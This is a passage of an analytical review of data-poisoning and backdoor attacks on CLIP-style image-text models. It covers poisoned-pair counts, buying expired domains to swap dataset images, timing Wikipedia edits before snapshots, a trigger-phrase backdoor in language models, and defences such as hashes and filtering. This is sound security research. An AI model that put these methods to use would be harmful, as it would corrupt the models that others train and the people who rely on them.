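A classifier trained on a picture of a dog labelled "basketball" can fit that example only by giving the picture that label. CLIP can fit the same false pair by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's, or the caption's towards the picture's. The attacker wants the picture's embedding to move, because moving the caption's only changes how CLIP represents the text.

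Carlini and Terzis therefore pair the picture with many different captions about basketball. Training can match the picture to all of them by moving its one embedding. Adjusting the text encoder instead would require moving the embedding of every caption, and training on the genuine basketball photographs in the dataset would counteract those moves.

Related captions also pull the picture in a common direction. If $P$ captions have embeddings of length one and an average cosine similarity of $c$ with each other, the length of their sum is

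$$\sqrt{P+P(P-1)c}$$

The combined pull of 100 captions is about 71 times that of one caption when $c = 0.5$, but only 10 times when the captions are unrelated ($c = 0$). This is why planted captions can do more damage than the same number of random mismatches.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) compares encoders before and after poisoning and finds that image embeddings change more than text embeddings. But when the researchers froze one encoder and trained the other on poisoned data, the attack had some effect whichever encoder they trained, and which one mattered more depended on which of two measures of success they used. So diverse captions probably cause most, but not all, of the change to happen in the image encoder.

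Even then, the attacker controls only where the model embeds the picture. Whether a classifier built on the model gives the intended label depends on choices made later. In this respect, Carlini and Terzis consider image-text models harder to poison than classifiers trained on labels.

### Three pairs in three million

They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, making 30 passes through the data. Each attack used a random picture, a random ImageNet class as the false label, and between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. Because one model can hold several separate targeted attacks, this part of the study needed only 32 models. An attack succeeded if the model gave the picture the false label when choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

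Attacks with three poisoned pairs among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and attacks with 15 among 15 million succeeded 20%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the attack.

The linear theory can't explain this result because it leaves out memorisation. In 30 passes, the model trains on the three pairs 90 times in total, which gives it many chances to memorise the picture.

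Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison. Their results suggest otherwise, since five times as many poisons succeeded half as often. If each setting had 32 trials, the standard errors are about 9 and 7 percentage points, so the lower success rate could be due to chance. Even so, there is no sign that the extra poisons helped.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues ran a much larger test on LAION-400M. They replaced images but left the captions alone, because an attacker who buys an expired web domain could change only the images. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they chose one unrelated picture and substituted it for the images in 1,000 pairs whose captions named the class. The trained model gave six of the ten pictures the false label.

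In the same model, the researchers tried to make an image generator's safety filter reject ten harmless pictures, again with 1,000 replacements for each. They succeeded with nine. A thousand pairs are 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The experiment shows that poisoning remains possible at that scale without writing any captions, but the researchers tested only one model and did not try fewer than 1,000 replacements per picture.

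### A patch that works on any picture

To plant the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis added a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the image to many different pictures and gave them captions about the target class. This design allows only one such backdoor per model, so they trained 32 models for each poisoning rate. With 300 poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, 0.01% of the total, the attack succeeded about half the time in zero-shot classification.

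The embeddings show what the patch does. Two random ImageNet pictures typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78. The model was treating pictures of unrelated things as near matches because they shared a patch. Carlini and Terzis turned this into a score that needs fewer training runs:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity with the patch} - \text{mean similarity without it}}{\text{standard deviation without it}}$$

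The paper's printed formula divides by the variance, but the paper describes the result in standard deviations. The rise from 0.1 to 0.78 gives a score of about 5.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on an image-text model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Most released CLIP models are larger still, so experiments on small models may understate their vulnerability.

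*CleanCLIP* (2023), which mainly proposes a defence, reports success rates above 50%, reaching 95% with only 75 poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions and 98% with 300. The 50% result used the same dataset, so the difference presumably comes from the training settings, the trigger, the target class or how successes were counted. Any figure for how many poisoned pairs a backdoor needs therefore applies only to one setup.

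### Whether captions make models easier to poison

Carlini and Terzis compare their poisoning rates with about 1% for earlier attacks on labelled data and 0.1% for semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. On those figures, attacking image-text models takes 100 to 10,000 times less poisoned data than attacking classifiers trained on labels. This could be because the models learn false associations from fewer examples or because attackers of web data can use cruder and more efficient poisons, but the comparison doesn't show which.

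The 1% figure comes from clean-label attacks, in which every added image must carry a label that looks correct to a person. The attacker can only alter the pictures subtly, so that training on them changes how the model classifies some other picture. An attacker of web data can write a false caption instead. The equivalent attack on a labelled dataset is to mislabel the target picture. Carlini (2021) says in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that a network that can memorise its training data will learn the wrong label, but that this attack is easy to detect. One mislabelled picture in ImageNet's training set would be 0.00008% of the data, slightly less than the three in 3 million that worked on CLIP. Carlini doesn't measure how often this attack succeeds, but it leaves little reason to think that labels protect a model once false ones get in.

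Percentages also make the older attacks look more demanding than they were. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated several of them under common conditions. One attack succeeded 88% of the time with only five poisoned images, which made up 1% of a final training set of 500. Another succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures.

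Ordinary flips and crops during training also weakened some of these attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added them, success fell from 88% to 19% for the attack with five poisons and from 92% to 51% for another. They also found that some supposedly clean poisons were visibly distorted, including an image of a cat that was no longer recognisable. A reviewer might have rejected those images, so even the clean-label figures can understate how hard it is to poison a checked dataset.

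In semi-supervised learning, an attacker who poisons the unlabelled data can't supply labels. The model predicts labels for these images and then trains on its predictions. Carlini's attack adds a series of images that gradually change from a correctly labelled example into the target picture, so the false label spreads from one image to the next. The added images make up about 0.1% of the unlabelled data. With image-text data, the attacker doesn't need such a series because they can put the false association directly in the caption.

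The better-supported claim is that attackers can add false pairs to web data more easily than to curated data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which proposes a defence, makes this claim separately from any claim about poisoning rates. Carlini and colleagues likewise point out that attacks on uncurated data don't have to look innocent to a human reviewer. Curation isn't a complete barrier, since ImageNet's reviewers missed many snakes labelled as similar snakes, but they would probably have caught a dog labelled "basketball".

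A fair test of the first claim would plant the same pictures in both kinds of dataset, with equally false labels and captions. The earlier experiment with watermarked chest X-rays came close to this, and the network trained on labels relied more on the planted shortcut than the one trained on reports. But most of those X-rays carried a watermark, so the result is weak evidence of what a handful of poisoned examples would do among millions.

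### Poisoned images without captions

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers can also plant backdoors in networks that train on images alone, without captions. The researchers used 100 ImageNet classes with about 1,300 images each, and pasted a patch onto half the images of one class, or about 650 images (0.5% of the dataset). After training each network, they fitted a simple classifier to its features using a small set of clean, labelled images.

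They then added the patch to the 5,000 validation images and counted how many images from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class. The table gives averages over ten target classes.

| Training method | Clean network | Poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 |

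Like SimCLR, the first three methods match two altered versions of the same picture. Saha and colleagues suggest that the patch makes this matching easier because it looks the same in both versions. Since the patch appears only on one class, the network also learns to associate it with that class. The other methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, use different tasks, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated, and were much less affected. However, they classified only about 20% of clean images correctly, so they aren't a practical defence.

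This backdoor resembles the Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's "carton" images, except that someone plants it deliberately. Its effect also depends on concentrating the patch in one class. When Saha and colleagues put the patch on 6,500 images chosen at random from all classes, it lowered accuracy on patched test images by only about five points, because the patch no longer indicated any particular class.

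The attack nearly disappeared when the poisoned share was 0.05% of the images, or about 65. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) notes that early backdoors of this kind were mostly less effective than those in labelled data, and raises the question of whether training without labels gives some natural resistance.

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack with poisoned images designed around the random cropping used in contrastive training. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 65% to 97% of the time, depending on the training method.

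They also trained ordinary classifiers on the poisons that Saha and colleagues had designed, which gives a rare comparison of training with labels and training on images alone, using the same poisons. Neither kind of training was consistently safer. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded 25% of the time with labels and 34% to 70% without them, but on CIFAR-10 it succeeded 81% of the time with labels and 40% to 69% without them.

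Chen and colleagues extended the attack to CLIP by giving the patched images captions about the target class, and it always succeeded. But they trained on only 50,000 pairs, 250 of which were poisoned. They describe this as 0.05% of the data, but it is 0.5%, so the test doesn't show that their method works at the very low rates reported for CLIP.

### Number or share

These experiments used datasets of very different sizes, so their ranking changes with the unit.

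| Attack | Poisons | Training examples | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled images, one target | 5 | 500 | 1% | 88% |
| Correctly labelled images, backdoor | 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 86% |
| Images alone, backdoor | 650 | 130,000 | 0.5% | 9% to 29% |
| Image-text pairs, backdoor | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |
| Image-text pairs, one target | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |

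The three backdoor attacks differ a hundredfold in the share of training data they poisoned but only about twofold in the number of poisoned examples. The two targeted attacks used five and three poisoned examples. Much of the apparent weakness of image-text models therefore comes from dividing similar numbers of poisoned examples by larger dataset sizes. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already concluded that the share poisoned is "not a useful metric for comparisons", because an attack's success at a fixed share depends on the size of the dataset.

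At web scale, it matters whether a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed percentage of the dataset. An attack on LAION-5B would take 300 pairs if that number is enough for a dataset of any size, but 585,000 if the attacker has to poison 0.01% of the pairs.

Carlini and Terzis tested whether dataset size affects the attack by using subsets of Conceptual Captions. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it weakened only at two and three million. They infer that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned pairs, and that beyond this threshold, adding clean data does little to stop it.

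Those results would fit equally well if an attack needed a fixed share of poisoned pairs rather than a fixed number. Seventy-five poisons are 0.0075% of a million pairs and less than 0.004% of two million, while 300 are 0.01% of three million, so a threshold of about 0.005% would produce the same pattern. The targeted attacks don't point to a constant number either, since the tests used 3 poisons for 3 million pairs, 15 for 15 million and 1,000 for 400 million. But these figures don't establish a constant share, because nobody looked for the smallest number that would work in the largest dataset.

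Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, provide better evidence that an attack's success doesn't depend only on the share of training pairs that are poisoned. They enlarged the dataset while keeping that share constant, so the number of poisoned pairs grew too. Success rose quickly and then levelled off, but it would not have changed if only the share mattered. However, their main experiments used only a million pairs, and a larger dataset also means more training steps, which could help the attack.

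The quality of the other captions also seems to matter. For one type of backdoor, Yao and colleagues needed up to 75 poisons in Conceptual Captions and 250 in YFCC to reach a similar success rate. They suggest that noisy captions make it harder for a model to learn any association, including a false one. This might also explain why Carlini and Terzis had less success with YFCC. If so, removing ordinary noise from a dataset could make the remaining poisons more effective, although neither study tested this directly.

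The strongest evidence that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, the attack worked with 250 of these documents but not with 100.

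This experiment can separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The attack failed on the smallest model with 100 documents, about 0.0014% of the standard training text, but succeeded on the largest with 250 documents, or 0.00016%, a share almost nine times smaller. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text, so the result applies to models and datasets that grow together. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and didn't check whether the backdoors would survive the further training that models get before release.

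No comparable experiment exists for image-text models. It would have to vary the number of poisons near the point where the attack starts to fail, at several dataset sizes up to hundreds of millions of pairs. Until someone runs it, the best evidence of what works at that scale is the experiment that replaced 1,000 images per target in LAION-400M, though a much smaller number might have been enough.

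## How much of a web dataset an outsider could change

An attacker who wants to get 1,000 false pairs into someone's copy of LAION-400M can't rely on a crawler finding a web page they publish. In the paper that reported the LAION-400M experiment, Carlini and colleagues describe two more reliable attacks, which work because the attacker knows in advance which pages a dataset uses.

### Buying the addresses

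Most web-scale image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Storage size (several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B's images) and concerns about copyright and privacy discourage builders from distributing the images. Users therefore download the images themselves, sometimes years after the builders did, and whoever controls an address at that point decides which image they get. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the builder and the user see different images at the same address.

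An attacker can take over a web address by buying its domain, because owners lease domain names by the year and anyone can register a name once its owner stops paying. To measure this risk, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May 2022 and again in August. They called a domain expired if all four lookups found no such domain, and buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale that August. They left out domains held by speculators, which are often slow and expensive to buy. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how many images an attacker could control with a given budget.

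The table shows the results for $10,000. The last column multiplies each share by the size of the dataset, so it is approximate.

| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Share for $10,000 | Images for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 460,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 680,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 380,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 1,100,000 |
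| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 240,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 19,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 3,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 6,000 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 800 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 300 |

Even $60 a year would have let an attacker control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. Spending $10,000 would have bought control of only about six times as many, because the attacker would start with the images that are cheapest to control. These figures are minimums because they leave out attackers who break into a website or tamper with unencrypted downloads, as well as site owners who change their own images.

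An attacker could buy a larger share of the images in the old face datasets, but a far larger number in the web-scale ones. Which kind is easier to poison depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of false examples or a fixed share of the dataset, and this is not yet settled.

The attack also requires people to keep downloading from the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for six months, answering each with "not found". They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, and if those images made up at least half of the visitor's requests to those domains. They saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Users downloaded the billion-image datasets less often than the smaller recent ones, because they usually fetch only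 a subset of the largest datasets.

### Captions are not the cause

The three face datasets label each photograph with the person's name instead of a caption, and they have the largest shares of images on expired domains. The exposure therefore comes from publishing image addresses instead of the files, and it tends to grow as a list ages. Age isn't the only factor, since COYO-700M was the newest of the ten datasets but had a larger share on expired domains than Conceptual Captions. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some domains had lapsed before the list came out.

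Newer labelled datasets can have the same weakness. Incidents1M, a collection of photographs of disasters and other incidents, also comes as a list of web addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes software that downloads 100,000 of these images, replacing dead links with others from the list and rejecting partial files and error pages. These checks don't show whether an intact image is the one people labelled.

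ImageNet's standard version avoids the problem because users download an archive of image files. If the builders also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the archive, users can confirm that their copy matches the original. The same method works for captioned web images if the builders can distribute the files.

### An attacker who can't write the captions

In most laboratory attacks, including those of Carlini and Terzis, the attacker chooses both the image and the caption, but a domain buyer has to use the captions already on the list.

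To make a model call a different picture an apple, a domain buyer must find enough captions that mention apples on domains they can afford. For the LAION-400M experiment, Carlini and colleagues chose target classes that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, and kept the total price below $1,000. The attack worked for most of their pictures, so fixed captions offer little protection for common words. They probably offer more for an obscure product or person, whose name may not appear in any caption on a domain that is for sale.

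Fixed captions may even help the attacker. They come from many different pages, so they already have the variety that Carlini and Terzis had to build into their captions deliberately. The pairs have also already passed the dataset's filters. LAION calculated its CLIP scores from the original images, so a replacement image isn't checked unless the user scores the pairs again after downloading them.

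### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack, called frontrunning poisoning, targets datasets built from sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Dataset builders use complete snapshots of the site, which the English Wikipedia makes twice a month. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time rarely reaches a dataset. But if the edit is live when the article is copied, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

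Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day. The software divides the articles into blocks by ID number and works through each block in order, at almost the same pace every time. Let $t_0$ be the time the current snapshot starts and $t_i$ the time it reaches article $i$, and let $t'_0$ and $t'_i$ be the same times for the previous snapshot. Then

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t'_i - t'_0)$$

If the last snapshot reached an article 5 hours and 20 minutes after starting, and the next one starts at midnight, the attacker can expect the article to be copied at about 5:20 a.m. Wikipedia doesn't publish the exact time it copies each article, but Carlini and colleagues estimated it from which edits appeared in a snapshot. They estimate that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour on average. About 32% of the reversions they studied took longer than an hour.

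They then estimated how often an edit could be made early enough to enter the snapshot but late enough not to be reverted first. For English Wikipedia, the estimate was 6.5% of articles. This is cautious about timing, because it requires the edit to come before the earliest possible copying time and last until the latest possible one. But it ignores account bans and limits on editing speed, so nobody could realistically alter 6.5% of Wikipedia at once. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

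Carlini and colleagues did not edit Wikipedia, and their analysis mainly concerns datasets for language models. If an image-text dataset were built from a Wikipedia snapshot, a malicious editor would have an advantage over someone who buys domains, because the editor could change captions as well as pictures.

Wikipedia could make it hard to predict when each article will be copied by copying articles in random order. If copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to remove a false edit, the edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an attacker who keeps restoring an edit or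 makes one too subtle for editors to notice.

### What integrity checks can do

The main defence for lists of addresses is a cryptographic hash, a code that changes if even one bit of a file changes. The builder publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any download whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the builders, those of six of the ten datasets added hashes (the four LAION sets, Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M). Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

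Hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset used them. COYO-700M has perceptual hashes, which stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. An attacker can defeat these by adjusting a different image until it produces the same hash.

Rejecting every image whose cryptographic hash has changed also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared their 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions with a download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, and a hash can't distinguish a resized photograph from a malicious replacement. LAION-400M's builders made checking optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, "many people prefer a high accuracy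 model to a secure one".

One concern in peer review was that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first released their paper. But there were already exceptions, such as CommonPool, which came with a hash for every image.

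Hashes also can't reveal changes made before they were computed. LAION computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, in response to the poisoning study and the year after the dataset came out (LAION, 2024). An image replaced in between would have a valid hash. Re-LAION-5B, a later version with 2,236 links to suspected child abuse images removed, is still a list of addresses, so its users have to check the hashes themselves.

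Security agencies now recommend similar measures. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, calls both attacks "viable threats" and advises dataset builders to publish hashes and recheck their links periodically. Because raw web crawls have no trusted original to hash, the guidance suggests accepting an image-caption pair from them only if it appears on many websites.

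### Dead links and archived copies

Links in these lists have continued to stop working. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. Later, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), only 99.6 million of the 128 million pairs in DataComp's medium-sized pool were still available. An attacker can't necessarily exploit a dead link. In 2022, at most 0.55% of the images in any part of LAION-5B were on expired domains, so most of the dead links were probably on domains that someone still owned. But given the pattern in the face datasets, the share of images on expired domains has probably grown since.

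People also still download from old lists of web addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* describes a crawl that had worked through 372 million of 941 million DataComp addresses by 3 April 2026. To limit the effect of dead links, *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) instead used copies of Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M archived in 2021, which also protected its data from later changes online.

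Some builders now distribute image files instead of only links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives its images partly because other people could change the linked versions, and *MONET* also includes its image files. Archiving doesn't protect against images replaced before the download, though. MONET took 46.3 million images from LAION-2B's list, so it could include such replacements if no filter removed them.

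### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the domain attack by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, they confirmed only one such domain among those with more than ten images. Its owner, a speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement.

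They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but that search was less conclusive. By their measure, 183 million images (45% of the dataset) had changed, across 4.2 million domains. They examined a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes. They could easily have missed a small attack, since 1,000 images would be a tiny fraction of all the changes.

Images can also change in misleading ways without an attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that some image addresses in Conceptual Captions now return a picture reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the old caption. This probably does little harm, because the captions paired with this picture are unrelated to each other.

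The same study found a more worrying accident, 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake that all have the same caption. They make up about 0.03% of the 2.3 million pairs the researchers could still download, a larger share than some deliberate backdoors need. The researchers used an optimisation method to find a trigger pattern for the cake that worked on 92% of ImageNet test images for their own model, and another that worked on 99% for a released OpenCLIP model.

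Such a search can produce a misleading pattern even for a model without a backdoor, so high success rates alone don't prove that the repeated pictures were responsible. The researchers also report that the patterns reproduced the cake, which is better evidence. But they counted the pictures in Conceptual Captions, whereas the OpenCLIP model was trained on Conceptual 12M.

Some artists have openly tried to poison training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes how users of the art site ArtStation protested after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion by uploading pictures reading "NoAI" to contaminate future training data. Others have turned to Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool that subtly alters a picture so that generators trained on it learn false associations. People downloaded it 250,000 times in five days, according to the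 university's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024).

Those downloads show that many people were interested in poisoning image data, but not how many altered pictures they published or whether any generator trained on them. An artist who posts an altered picture has to wait for a crawler to collect it and for the picture and its caption to pass the dataset builder's filters, whereas someone who buys an expired domain already knows that its addresses are on the dataset's list.

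## What filtering and rewriting captions do for robustness

Anything that reaches a dataset's list of addresses, by attack or by accident, still has to pass the builder's filters. Builders judge these filters mainly by the trained model's accuracy on a standard test such as ImageNet and on naturally shifted images such as sketches. Few builders measure resistance to attack. Existing tests suggest that the most widely used filter, a minimum CLIP score, improves both accuracies but can make a model easier to attack.

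### Selecting pairs by CLIP score

The DataComp benchmark compares filters while holding everything else constant. Entrants choose a subset of CommonPool, train a CLIP model on it with a fixed network and settings, and run the model on 38 tests. The number of examples seen during training is also fixed, at the size of the pool, so if a filter keeps 30% of the pool, the model goes through each pair a little over three times.

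Gadre and colleagues tried several simple filters. The table shows their results for a pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs and a ViT-B/16 image network. The last column shows average accuracy on six shifted variants of ImageNet.

| Filter | What it keeps | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| Basic | English captions and images of reasonable length, size and shape | 298 million | 51.6% | 42.3% |
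| LAION-style | English captions scoring above 0.28 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 130 million | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| Text-based | English captions that contain an ImageNet class name | 317 million | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| Image-based | Images that resemble ImageNet's | 293 million | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| CLIP score | The top 30% by the score of OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 | 384 million | 57.8% | 47.4% |
| Image-based and CLIP score | Pairs that pass both | 140 million | 63.1% | 50.8% |

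Dropping pairs at random never helped, so the gains come from which pairs a filter removes. Filtering raises accuracy on both standard and shifted images, but accuracy on shifted images stays between 79% and 83% of standard accuracy in every row, so the models still lose about the same share of their accuracy when the images change.

The benefit of a CLIP-score filter also depends on how many unrelated captions are left to remove. LAION's pairs have already passed such a filter. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) dropped the lower-scoring half of a sample of 64 million LAION pairs, and the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7%. Once most of the unrelated captions are gone, a higher score no longer means that a pair is more useful for learning about objects. Parrot captions probably explain much of this.

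### Training with and without printed words

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* shows how much these captions reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on equally large samples from LAION-2B, with and without images that contain text. The table gives the models' accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training images | ResNet-50, 3 million | ResNet-50, 12 million | ViT-B, 3 million | ViT-B, 12 million |
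|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 36.0% | 13.1% | 31.4% |
| Without printed text | 22.8% | 40.9% | 16.2% | 37.0% |
| With printed text only | 7.1% | 12.9% | 5.2% | 12.9% |

Printed text does little harm if the caption doesn't repeat it. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million images whose text shared no words with their captions reached 19.3% accuracy, close to the result for the random sample. Accuracy was 3.1% when at least 30% of the caption's words appeared in the image, and 1.2% when all of them did. Some of this drop must come from the pictures, since a book cover captioned only with its title seldom shows an ordinary object.

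Maini and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that separates the two. They added different kinds of image-caption pairs to 180,000 pairs from ImageNet-Captions. A pair with the caption written across its own photograph was about as useful as one with the plain photograph. Writing a caption across an unrelated picture, so that the printed words were the only link, hurt about as much as a plain mismatch. Removing such a pair helped roughly three times as much as adding a good one. They measured this on only ten ImageNet classes, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

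CLIP scores don't reveal the harm done by text in training images. Lin and colleagues grouped LAION pairs by how much the score fell when they painted over the text in the image. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.376, and a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score rose had an average original score of 0.319, and the model trained on them reached 18.1%. The gap in scores is partly due to how the pairs were grouped, because only a pair with a high score can lose that much. Still, a filter that ranks by score would put the first group ahead of the second.

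### Masking the text and scoring again

T-MARS is a filter designed for image-caption pairs that match only because of words printed in the image. Maini and colleagues first sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 21%, only the printed words matched the caption. In another 19%, both the words and the picture matched it, as when a photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" is captioned "vintage wine". Deleting every image with matching text would also remove this second group, which is useful for training.

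The method first finds the regions of an image that contain text, without having to read it, and fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. A CLIP model then scores how well the masked image matches its original caption. The filter drops the lowest-scoring half of the pairs, and training uses the unmasked images of the rest.

On 64 million LAION pairs, T-MARS raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5% and its accuracy on shifted images from 23.2% to 27.5%. In the hand-sorted sample, it removed 95 of the 103 pairs connected only by printed words and kept 46 of the 96 in which both the printed words and the picture matched the caption. The filtered data therefore still contains many parrot captions, and a model trained on it can still learn to read from them. Maini and colleagues report only accuracy, so it isn't known how far T-MARS reduces typographic attacks.

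Lin and colleagues applied the stricter approach to LAION-2B by removing every image in which their software found text. They also kept only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a sufficient score for visual appeal, and deleted near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. To measure how well a model recognizes written words, they printed single words on blank backgrounds and computed the similarity between each image and the same word as text.

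| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | Shifted images | Similarity of printed word and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free LAION subset | 107 million | 52.6% | 40.4% | 0.163 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 400 million | 63.3% | 48.5% | 0.317 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 66.6% | 52.2% | 0.368 |
| CommonPool, medium, unfiltered | 128 million | 17.6% | 15.2% | 0.268 |
| CommonPool, large, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 37.8% | 0.338 |

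The text-free model is 14 points less accurate on ImageNet than the one trained on all of LAION-2B. The main cause is probably the much smaller number of training pairs rather than the lack of text. By the paper's counts, about 900 million LAION-2B images have no detected text, so the other steps removed most of the data. In the smaller runs, where the amount of data stayed the same, leaving out images with text raised accuracy.

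### Replacing the scoring model

Another way to avoid CLIP's mistakes is to let a different model decide whether a caption fits. Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, in *Sieve*, use a captioning model that learned from 14 million fairly clean pairs. It writes eight captions $g_1,\dots,g_8$ for each image. The method deletes phrases such as "a photo of", which make unrelated sentences look alike, and a small language model $S$ turns each caption and the alt-text $T$ into embeddings. The pair's score is the best match:

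$$\mathrm{Sieve}(I,T)=\max_{j}\,\cos\big(S(g_j),\,S(T)\big)$$

One example in the Sieve paper is a photograph of a living room with the alt-text "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand". Its CLIP score is 0.30, enough to pass LAION's English cut-off of 0.28. The captioning model described it as "a living room with a large window and a couch", and its Sieve score is only 0.12. A photograph captioned "The Great Sphinx of Giza" fails the cut-off with a CLIP score of 0.25, but its Sieve score is 0.91.

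This works only if the captioning model learns from clean data. Adding 115 million noisy LAION pairs to its training data lowered the final CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 29.6% to 27.9%, even though adding them had improved the captions in earlier tests.

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found the same sensitivity in CLIP models used as filters. They trained filters on 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, replacing a growing share with unfiltered web pairs. The filter's own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but the quality of the data it selected dropped as soon as a small share was unfiltered, and eventually the data was only slightly better than unfiltered data. A model's ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how well it filters. One model that was 30% less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP selected data just as well.

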